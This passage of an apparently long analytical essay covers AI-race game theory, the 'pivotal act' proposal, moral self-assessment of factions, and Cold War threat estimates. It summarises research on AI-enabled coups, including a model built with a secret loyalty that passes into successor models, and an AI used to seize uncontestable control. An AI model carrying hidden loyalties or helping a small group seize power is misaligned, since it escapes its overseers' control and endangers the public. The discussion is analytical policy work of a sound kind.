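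*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could make cooperation possible. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. It argues that, under these assumptions, a race invites war between great powers and the loss of control over AI, and would also undermine liberal democracy. It therefore calls the situation a trust dilemma, in which both sides would choose restraint if they could rely on each other.

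### How bad a disaster has to be

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, calculates how likely disaster must be before an agreement not to build superintelligence is stable. If winning is worth W and a disaster does harm D, a country whose rival has stopped should stop too when the chance of disaster is above W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

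The cost of losing the race does not appear in this formula, since a country that builds alone cannot lose. But it affects how much trust an agreement needs. Suppose winning is worth 1, a disaster −9, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If losing is worth −1, then under the post's payoffs a country has reason to build once it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to build. If losing is worth −5, the figure falls to 29%. The situation therefore remains a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma even when a country dreads its rival winning, but much less suspicion is enough to break the agreement.

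W may also be larger for leaders than for their countries. A commenter on the post points out that rapid progress in AI could determine whether a leader dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* distinguishes a country that will pause if its rival does from one that will pause even while its rival races. If the two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and it is fairly clear what building superintelligence requires, the paper's formulas imply that a country should join a pause when losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. It should pause alone only when losing control would be at least 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, a country should pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because each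 side is less confident that cutting corners will bring victory.

The incentives differ when one country is ahead. If it has a 95% chance of winning when both are equally careful, it should be careful whatever its rival does. The country behind should still race unless losing control would be about 3.9 times as bad as victory would be good. This partly supports the American argument that a comfortable lead allows more time for safety, but it also implies that the lead gives the other side a reason to take risks.

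In these formulas, even if both countries "pause", one of them still ends up with superintelligence, safely, and may dominate the other. Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that somebody will build AGI. Both models therefore compare a careful race with a reckless one. They leave out a world in which nobody seizes control, which is the alternative the preemption argument has to be weighed against. The LessWrong post does include a future in which nobody builds superintelligence.

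### Why Tan reaches the opposite conclusion

Tan's finding that a shared catastrophe does nothing to slow a race comes from comparing two payoffs. The player who deploys first pays an investment cost, I. With probability π the AI is safe and that player wins a prize, V. Otherwise both players lose D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

first player: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second player: −(1 − π)D.

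Subtracting the second from the first leaves πV − I, because the disaster term cancels out. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Each player prefers going first to going second whenever V is above I/π, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V is above a higher threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In it, players deploy even though they expect a loss, because they expect to lose more by coming second.

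Suppose AI has an 80% chance of being safe, investment costs 10, and each player loses 100 in a disaster. Players will race for any prize above 12.5, although deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is above 37.5. If each player would lose 1,000 instead, deployment is worthwhile only for a prize above 262.5, but players will still race for anything above 12.5.

The subtraction is correct only if the rival is certain to deploy when the player doesn't, and with the same chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the rival will deploy with probability q. A player who waits then expects to lose q(1 − π)D, and should deploy only for a prize above

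(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π.

With the smaller disaster, the prize needed is 12.5 when q is 1, 25 when q is 0.5 and 37.5 when q is 0. With the larger one, it triples from 12.5 to 37.5 when q falls from 1 to just 0.9. The size of the disaster therefore matters again if there is even a one-in-ten chance that the rival will hold back.

The same reasoning reconciles Tan with Abraham and colleagues. Let g be what a player gains by acting instead of leaving the field to a rival that acts, and c the expected loss that both suffer if anyone acts. If the rival is going to act anyway, the loss comes regardless and acting gains g. If the rival would have held back, acting gains g but also brings the loss, for a total of g − c. Acting is therefore better when q is above

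q* = 1 − g/c.

In the RAND example with a shared cost of 30, the action threshold is 1 − 20/30, or one third. With a cost of 100, it would be 0.8. Abraham and colleagues ask whether restraint can last once both players expect it, so that q is 0. It can whenever c is larger than g. Tan sets q at 1 because the race he describes is already under way, and 1 is above the threshold however large c becomes.

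Neither model determines q, so Schelling's mechanism is needed to explain it. A larger shared loss raises everyone's threshold and makes it harder for fear to spread. But in both models the threshold stays below 1 as long as going first offers some gain, so a race that everyone expects will continue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* avoids this result because a careful country in its model can still win, and its care then prevents a disaster. The models therefore also disagree about whether holding back against a reckless rival makes anyone safer.

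Tan's proposed remedies change g or make the leader liable for deploying an unsafe system. If the winner had to give the loser half the prize, going first would gain nothing and would still require the investment, so the threshold would rise above 1. In the example with the smaller disaster, giving the loser 40% is enough to stop players from deploying before deployment benefits them jointly. But nobody could make a winner with uncontestable control keep a promise to share. Tan also expects inspections to calm the early part of a race but set off a sprint near the end, when the trailing side sees that its rival is about to win.

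### Thinking oneself safer

Tan then models benevolent preemption. If a player believes that its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the disaster term no longer cancels out. The player sees an extra benefit in going first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. In the example, a player that puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 70% would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

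The premium grows with D, so the players most afraid of a disaster have the most reason to hurry. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that showed how dangerous AI was, would not stop a race and might speed it up. The speeding up applies to players who are convinced that they are safer than their rivals. The claim that a warning shot would not stop a race again depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the rival might not deploy, a frightening accident would raise the threshold for acting.

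Tan says the saviour premium formalises the unilateralist's curse, but it leaves out the errors of judgement that produce the curse. Tan assumes that one player's chance of safety is higher than the other's. If that is true and the rival is certain to deploy, going first makes a disaster less likely.

The curse arises once the developers' estimates contain errors. Suppose all the developers are equally safe, but each independently estimates its advantage over the others with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10 percentage points. Each then has a 16% chance of believing it is at least 10 points safer than the others, which in the example is enough to make it deploy needlessly. With five developers, at least one will probably believe this.

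Abraham and colleagues also leave out such errors, since they assume both countries agree about the benefits and dangers. The governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model are uncertain about each other's preferences but make no mistakes about their own. The curse and the spread of fear are therefore separate problems, but the curse can cause fear to spread. A well-meaning faction that has badly overestimated the threat will act whatever its rivals intend, and to them it looks just like a committed aggressor. When thresholds are low, a small chance of meeting such a faction is enough to alarm everyone else.

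### The pivotal act

Some people who worry about AI have proposed that a careful group should end the race by winning it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that the first group able to control a sufficiently powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", which would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. He illustrates the power this would take with an AI that destroys the world's graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. Nobody could contest such an act, so it would be a seizure of control even if the group gave up its power soon afterward.

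Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected in 2022 that intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before anyone is able to do it. Companies and governments that learn of a group's plan to shut them down by force have reason to distrust the group, get ahead of it or stop it. In the calmer of the two cases above, for example, a faction has a 17% chance of trying to seize control. That chance rises to 38% if the faction comes to believe that a rival is as likely as not to carry out a pivotal act, and to 69% if it is certain of this. The careful group that made the plan would then see its rivals hurrying and conclude that it had been right about them.

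The same suspicion can arise inside the group. Its members would have to decide who would give the order, and they might be as unwilling to trust one person with that power as OpenAI's other founders were to trust Elon Musk.

One reply is that companies and states already have reason to race, for money and power, so a small group's intentions will hardly affect them. This reply assumes, as Tan does, that q is close to 1 whatever the group does. That is plausible if the group is a handful of researchers with very little computing power, but they could not carry out the act anyway. It is much less plausible if the group is a leading developer, whose plans its competitors and several governments watch closely.

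Defenders of the proposal also doubt that anything gentler would work in time. Some point out that even the Covid pandemic did not persuade governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. If they are right, the proposal may be justified even though it alarms rivals. They still have to weigh that alarm, because it makes the careful group less likely to finish first and gives it less time to be careful.

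The group could try to keep its plan secret, but people have discussed pivotal acts publicly for years, and rivals would only have to suspect such a plan to respond to it. It could also promise to act only if someone else was about to deploy a dangerous system. That is less threatening than an unconditional plan, but Schelling's gunslingers also intend to shoot only if the other is about to, and each still has to guess when the other will think that moment has come. Rivals would have more reason to believe the promise if the group let outsiders decide whether the danger was real, but the group would then have to accept that they might say no.

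## Whether a faction can know that it is the better one

A faction that means to act first has to judge both its rival and itself, because premise 2 requires the rival to be worse and premise 4 requires the faction's own control to be good enough. People often defend both premises by saying "we are the better side". This may mean that the faction treats people better than its rival does, which anyone can check against a long record. It may instead mean that the faction would go on treating people well if nobody could stop or remove it. No modern government has been in that situation, and the record of governments that others could stop is weak evidence of how the faction would behave in it.

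### What the symmetry objection shows

A common objection to premise 2 is that every faction would claim to be the better one. Anthropic fears a Chinese lead, China's minister of state security fears AI in the hands of hostile forces, and several American companies began because their founders distrusted the others. If five factions each believe they would govern best, at least four are mistaken.

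The objection is right that conviction proves little. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of factions that are better than their rivals feel sure that they are better, and so do 90% of those that are worse. A faction that starts at even odds and then notices that it feels sure should raise its confidence only to 51%. If it also has a trait found in 80% of the better factions and only 5% of the worse ones, such as a leader who left office after losing an election, it should be 94% confident that it is better.

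But a claim that every faction can make may still be true of one of them. In 1940 the British and German governments each told their citizens that their cause was just. A neutral observer who concluded that neither cause was better would have made a terrible mistake. To answer the objection, a faction needs evidence that its rival could not match.

### Giving ground and standing firm

Philosophers disagree about what people should do when someone equally capable reaches the opposite conclusion. David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends dividing a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each, and another, whose arithmetic has been just as reliable in the past, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first should become much less confident, even if $43 is correct, because one may not use the disputed calculation to decide how much the friend's answer counts.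 Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, similarly holds that people should be only as confident of being right as they would have predicted before they knew what the disagreement was.

Applied crudely, this would require an American official who is 90% sure that American control would be better and a Chinese official who is 10% sure of it to both move to 50%. Elga avoids that result with the example of two people who disagree about abortion and nearly every related question. They have too little common ground to judge each other equally reliable, so neither has to treat the other as an equal. Officials in Washington and Beijing who disagree about liberty, order and history are in much the same position. But the exemption applies to both officials, so it doesn't show whose confidence is justified.

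Thomas Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, gives more support to keeping one's view despite disagreement. He argues that what people should believe depends on all their evidence, and that two people who have both misread it don't become reasonable by adopting a view midway between theirs. If American officials have read the evidence about Xinjiang correctly and Chinese officials have not, the Americans may remain more confident. This is a plausible account of what justifies a belief, but it is hard to use as advice, because a faction that has misread the evidence will also think its reading is correct.

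A faction that seizes control imposes its opinion on everyone who disagrees, and those people may never get another vote. The faction therefore needs evidence that would persuade someone who did not already share its values. People who disagree about abortion, by contrast, can live with the disagreement and keep voting on it.

### How well people judge themselves

Psychologists have measured how far people overrate their own goodness. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students at Cornell University whether they would buy a flower in an upcoming charity sale. Eighty-three percent expected to buy one, and on average the students predicted that 56% of their peers would. In fact 43% did, so the students overestimated their peers by 13 points and themselves by 40. If factions make the same mistake, premise 4 is less reliable than premise 2.

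In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017), Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on morality, sociability and competence. Some may really have been better than average, so the researchers estimated how much superiority each person could reasonably claim. Nearly everyone claimed more than that, and the excess was largest for morality. The basic finding has held up. In 2021, Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated a 1985 experiment on such self-ratings with more than 1,500 people and got the same result.

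People also judge their own side more generously than its rivals. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp reported that American students approved of the same international actions more when the United States took them than when the Soviet Union did. Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges (2014) surveyed 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Members of each group tended to attribute their own side's aggression to love of their own people and the other side's to hatred. The bias shrank when the researchers paid Americans for accurate answers about the opposing party.

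Governments employ analysts to find out what rivals want, which may correct some of their bias in their own favor, but they rarely ask those analysts to assess their own government. Chinese officials are presumably as prone to this bias as American ones. Both sides therefore have reason to be less certain that they are the better one, though this doesn't show that they are equally good.

### The record of democracies

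The best case for democracies rests on what they do, not on their opinion of themselves. When a ruling party loses an election and hands over power, it does something no dictatorship can do and remain a dictatorship. Donald Trump disputed his defeat in 2020, and his supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying it, but he left office on schedule. Courts that rule against the government are similar evidence. Even an observer who does not rank liberty above order can accept this evidence, because China's own constitution promises freedom of speech and assembly.

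Another test is whether a government lets its people leave. More than two and a half million people left East Germany before its government closed the border in Berlin in 1961. A government that has to lock its citizens in can hardly claim that they prefer it, even though some of those who left wanted higher wages more than liberty.

Statistics on repression also favour democracies, though not all of them. In *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, Christian Davenport and David Armstrong (2004) compared countries between 1976 and 1996 and found that state violence decreased with more democracy only above a certain level of democracy. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2005) also found that only the most democratic states treated people better, and that competition between parties mattered more than other features of democracy. This supports premise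 2, but it also suggests that democratic governments behave well largely because an opposition could replace them, and a seizure of control might remove that possibility.

If a democracy won control of advanced AI, most of the people it dominated would be foreigners, who have never been able to vote it out. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke counted about seventy American attempts to replace other governments during the Cold War, nearly all of them secret. How a democracy treats its own citizens is therefore an incomplete guide to how it would treat everyone else.

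### Whom other countries trust

People in other countries have less reason to favor either side. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, the European Union ranked first in trust to regulate AI, the United States second and China last. China ranked first in Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), which covers twelve other countries, most of them middle-income. Because the two surveys cover different countries, they do not show that anyone changed their mind. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, asked about personal freedoms and foreign policy, while Gallup asked people in more than 130 countries whether they approved of each power's leadership.

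| Survey | What people said | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 25 countries, 2025 | They trust it to regulate AI effectively | 37% | 27% | 53% |
| Pew Research Center, 12 countries, 2026 | They trust it to regulate AI effectively | 35% | 43% | 34% |
| Schulman and colleagues, 36 countries, 2026 | Its government respects its people's freedoms | 39% | 26% | – |
| Schulman and colleagues, 17 middle-income countries, 2026 | It interferes in other countries a great deal or a fair amount | 75% | 45% | – |
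| Gallup, over 130 countries, 2025 | They approve of its leadership | 31% | 36% | – |

All the figures are medians across countries, so a small country counts as much as a large one. They give some support to the democratic case, since more people think the American government respects its citizens' freedoms than think the Chinese government does. But that advantage is shrinking. In Sweden, the share who think the American government respects these freedoms fell from 61% in 2021 to 27% in 2026. People in the middle-income countries also judge the United States more harshly than they judge China on conduct abroad, which matters more to people who would live under another country's power.

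In both AI surveys, neither the United States nor China has the trust of half the public in the typical country. The answers also partly reflect how much people like each country in general. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Trusting a country to regulate AI is also much weaker support than wanting it to hold power that nobody can contest, and none of these surveys asked whether people wanted that.

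Most publics, like most factions, favor their own side. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, found that a median of 55% across the countries surveyed trusted their own country to regulate AI well. Among Americans, 44% did and 47% did not, with Republicans much more trusting than Democrats. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, against a global average of 54%. Anyone who wants the American government to have unchecked control of AI has to explain why so many Americans do not trust it even to regulate the technology.

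### Whether the winner would stay good

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015), in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, let people divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could increase their own pay by choosing an option that left the group with less. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders did this more often when they had more followers or more freedom to choose. In the second experiment, with 240 people, more honest leaders behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

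Other research is less clear. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, found that power made people more selfish if being moral was not very important to them, and less selfish if it was. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) reported that people who recalled a time when they held power became worse at seeing another person's point of view, but Many Labs 3 (2016) repeated one of their experiments with about 2,700 students and did not find the effect. The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, deserves almost no weight because Thibault Le Texier (2019) showed from its archives that the experimenters had told the guards how to behave.

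Studies of presidents are better evidence than studies of students. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Mila Versteeg and colleagues studied presidents since 2000 who had reached the end of their last constitutionally allowed term. About a third tried to stay on, though such attempts were less common in established democracies. Courts seldom stopped them, and the attempts that failed usually did so because the public resisted. A president with uncontested control of advanced AI might not have to fear such resistance.

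Even a leader whom power did not change would eventually hand it to a successor. Suppose that each government inheriting uncontested control has a 5% chance of using it to abolish elections and rule as a tyranny. Over ten governments, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the faction's rule is worth 60 when it stays good and 0 when it ends in tyranny, the expected value of seizing control is 36. If a world in which no one seizes control is worth 100 and the rival's rule is worth 0, the action threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.64. A faction that judges premise 4 by the character of its present leaders overlooks the risk from their successors.

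### Whose hands the power would be in

"Democratic control" of AI would in practice mean control by particular people, possibly very few. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought. If AI freed autocrats from depending on human enforcers, it would also free a plotter in a democracy from having to persuade soldiers and officials to cooperate.

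The paper describes several routes. A head of state could insist on military and government AI that obeys him personally, even when his orders are illegal. A company executive could have a secret loyalty built into a model. That model might then pass the loyalty on to successors it helped design, and the armed forces could adopt them without knowing about the loyalty. A handful of people in a company or a government project could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons and break into computer networks.

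Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the paper can show that these routes are plausible but not how likely they are. As long as armies consist mostly of people, soldiers can still refuse to take part. But acting on the preemption argument tends to create the conditions that Davidson and his co-authors fear. A secret national project far ahead of everyone else would give a small, security-cleared staff access to capabilities that nobody outside could match.

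Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and outside experts to check the models for hidden loyalties. They want several institutions to have access to the strongest systems, so that each can keep the others in check. They think powerful people could agree to these measures now, because none of them yet knows who will be in a position to seize power.

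In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also counts his own side among the dangers. He lists the actors he fears might use AI to seize power, in order of concern: the CCP, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for him as the head of one. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but he worries that AI tools could get round these because they need so few people to operate them. He says some of the safeguards are already eroding.

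Amodei would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He thinks existing law may not be enough, because the American government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution, and AI could then work out from the recordings who was disloyal. He would therefore support new legislation or even a constitutional amendment. Autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI have legitimate defensive uses, so he asks for strict oversight of them rather than a ban, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. His main fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button". He suggests that companies could publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

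These limits are a better defence of premise 4 than assurances about anyone's character, since they are meant to work even under bad leaders. But someone outside the executive must be able to enforce them. Amodei also proposes an international taboo on the worst abuses, and even treating some of them as crimes against humanity, but he does not say who could enforce the taboo against his coalition of democracies once that coalition was predominant.

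### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Members of the coalition have already fought over who sets such limits. Anthropic supplied Claude to the American military under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered the department to include "any lawful use" in its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk. The government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

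Both sides could appeal to democratic principles. The Pentagon held that private suppliers should not dictate how it uses what it buys, and voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Yet a promise to obey the law gives people little protection if the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. The refusal also had limited practical effect at first. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a *Washington Post* report that the Pentagon kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

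The courts have also disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found it hard to believe the government feared sabotage, since Hegseth had just proposed compelling Anthropic to provide its technology.

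In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a different statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case concerned risks from an "adversary", whereas this one covers risks from "any person". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but basing its decision on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

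That is a sensible way to judge any faction that cites its good motives as a reason to give it power. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the military considered necessary. Anthropic feared that officials would use AI for surveillance and killing with too few people able to object. The first worry resembles one danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a developer who secretly shapes what military AI will do, and the second resembles another, officials whose AI does whatever they say.

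The dispute supports the democratic case in one way. A company defied the military, sued it and won in one court. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta took the company's side. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the Chinese army. But the appeals court let the Pentagon exclude the company for insisting on two of the limits that Amodei relies on to make democratic control of AI safe.

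In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

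## How accurate estimates of a rival's threat have been

Premise 1 of the preemption argument is a forecast that a rival will seize control if the faction holds back. Governments and scientists made several forecasts about rivals in the twentieth century, and archives and defectors later revealed what those rivals had been doing. Some of the forecasts put the threat far too high, and others put it far too low.

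### Rotblat and the German bomb

In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) explained publicly for the first time why he had worked on the atomic bomb and why he stopped. He had discovered in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction. He recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he first tried to forget the discovery, because he thought scientists should not make weapons, but he worried that German scientists might have fewer scruples. Much of the research on fission came from Germany, and he thought a bomb could win the war for Hitler. He began the work after Germany overran his native Poland.

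Rotblat did not intend anyone to use the bomb. In the 1985 article, he says he convinced himself that Britain needed one so that it could stop Hitler from using his by threatening to retaliate. Building a deterrent falls far short of seizing control, but his argument rested on the same kind of premise, that a worse actor would otherwise have the weapon alone.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, early in 1944 and soon came to think that Germany was very unlikely to build a bomb first. The Americans were spending enormous sums and were still far from finishing, and Germany was losing the war. He stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. Late that year he learned that they had abandoned their project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

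According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial programme like the American one. The Allies confirmed this two years later through Alsos, a mission that followed their armies into Europe. In the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, recalls finding proof at Strasbourg in November 1944 that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research. British scientists may have known sooner. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) holds that they learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but made little effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they were told.

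Rotblat's fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939, when Germany had excellent physicists and a government that would have used one. The Allies' larger mistake was to leave their estimate of the threat almost unchanged for two years after Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb. The possibility of a shortcut helps explain this, since almost nothing the Allies could observe from outside would have ruled it out.

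The project continued after its original reason disappeared. Rotblat asked his colleagues why they stayed, and the most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Rotblat also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, which was then an American ally.

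Parts of this story are uncertain. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the British pushed Rotblat out because Groves was quarrelling with them over foreign scientists and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. Groves's remark about the Soviets also depends on Rotblat's memory four decades later, though Brown and Wellerstein both find it plausible. In a comment on the article, Groves's biographer Stan Norris says that Groves was convinced by early December 1944 that there was no German bomb, and tried to keep the news from spreading so that the scientists would keep working.

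### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States. Weeks later, the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies had to guess how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would deploy, and for three years their guesses suggested it was about to overtake the United States. The table compares the forecasts in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) with the figures the agencies reached once they had better photographs.

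| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | Probably 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in operation |
| September 1961, dissent by Air Force intelligence | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |

Even the estimate of 10 to 25 was somewhat high. The February 1960 forecast was therefore too high by a factor of at least six. It still stood that November, when John F. Kennedy won the presidency after campaigning on the missile gap. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare also set patterns in the nuclear arms race that lasted through the Cold War.

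The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but almost none about production. They knew that the Soviet Union could build a large force and thought it had strong reasons to want one, so they predicted a large, steady build-up. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first missiles, which were too cumbersome, and wait for a better design. The analysts would have preferred not to give numbers, but military planners needed them.

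When the agencies failed to find missile bases, they reasoned that a lack of firm evidence did not mean a lack of missiles. This was reasonable while they could see little of Soviet territory, but it meant that an unsuccessful search barely lowered the estimate. Once coverage improved, failing to find bases became evidence against a large force. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) put eight launchers at a typical base, so a force of 140 to 200 would have needed roughly 18 to 25 bases. By then the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where bases were most likely, and had found three bases under construction and two other possible ones.

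Air Force intelligence still disagreed. One of its four main reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated a substantial ICBM force. This inference is risky because a weak country may also act aggressively to hide its weakness. The Soviet government had worked hard to exaggerate its missile force, so it too benefited for a while from the high American estimate. The Air Force, which would operate most of the weapons bought in response, often gave higher figures than the CIA, while the Army, which competed with the Air Force for money, often gave lower ones.

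The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the agency's estimates of Soviet missile strength "reasonable, although erroneous". The agency is judging its own work, but the description may be fair. Its analysts shared evidence with other agencies, invited dissent and consulted dozens of outside experts. That their estimates were still wrong makes the episode more worrying for anyone who would act on such estimates. The analysts concluded that American forces would be in the greatest danger in mid-1961. A president who believed both this and the argument for preemption would have had a reason to attack the Soviet Union before then, when it had only a handful of missiles.

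### War while only one side had the bomb

From 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, several prominent people wanted it to use or threaten force before the Soviet Union could build its own. General Leslie Groves wrote in January 1946 that if Americans were ruthlessly realistic, they would not let any country they did not fully trust make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to make them before it could threaten the United States.

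The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, wanted the West to press the Soviet Union to join an international government, even at the risk of war. In 1946 he wrote that the Soviets would almost certainly agree under such pressure, and that if they stayed out, war would come sooner or later. In a talk at Westminster School in London in November 1948, he said the choices were war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. He later denied having advocated preventive war, but admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959.

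In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, privately told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany. That October he argued in public that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it made its demands before the Soviets had the bomb. He expected them to behave much worse once they had it.

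President Harry Truman did not take this advice, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Neither the great war that Russell expected nor Western submission followed. The Soviet Union never attacked Western Europe, and it broke up in 1991. But the forecasts had some basis. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, less than a year after his first bomb test, and some historians think the bomb made him bolder. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba, and Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even.

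The peaceful outcome of the Cold War is weak evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of the 42 years from 1949 to 1991, the superpowers would still have had a 66% chance of avoiding it. At 2% a year, they would have had a 43% chance. The outcome does refute the claim that war or submission was certain. Russell's three choices depended on that claim and left out the long, dangerous stalemate that occurred.

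### Dangers that governments underestimated

American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the earliest the Soviet Union might have a bomb was mid-1950, and that the most probable date was mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August, and on 20 September a CIA office repeated the forecast. Groves had thought that the Soviets might need twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, were much closer in 1944, when they warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years.

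Spies helped the Soviet programme, and American security officers suspected the wrong people. When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily showed that much of it was invented. Klaus Fuchs, another member of the British team, was a Soviet spy, and in 1945 he gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

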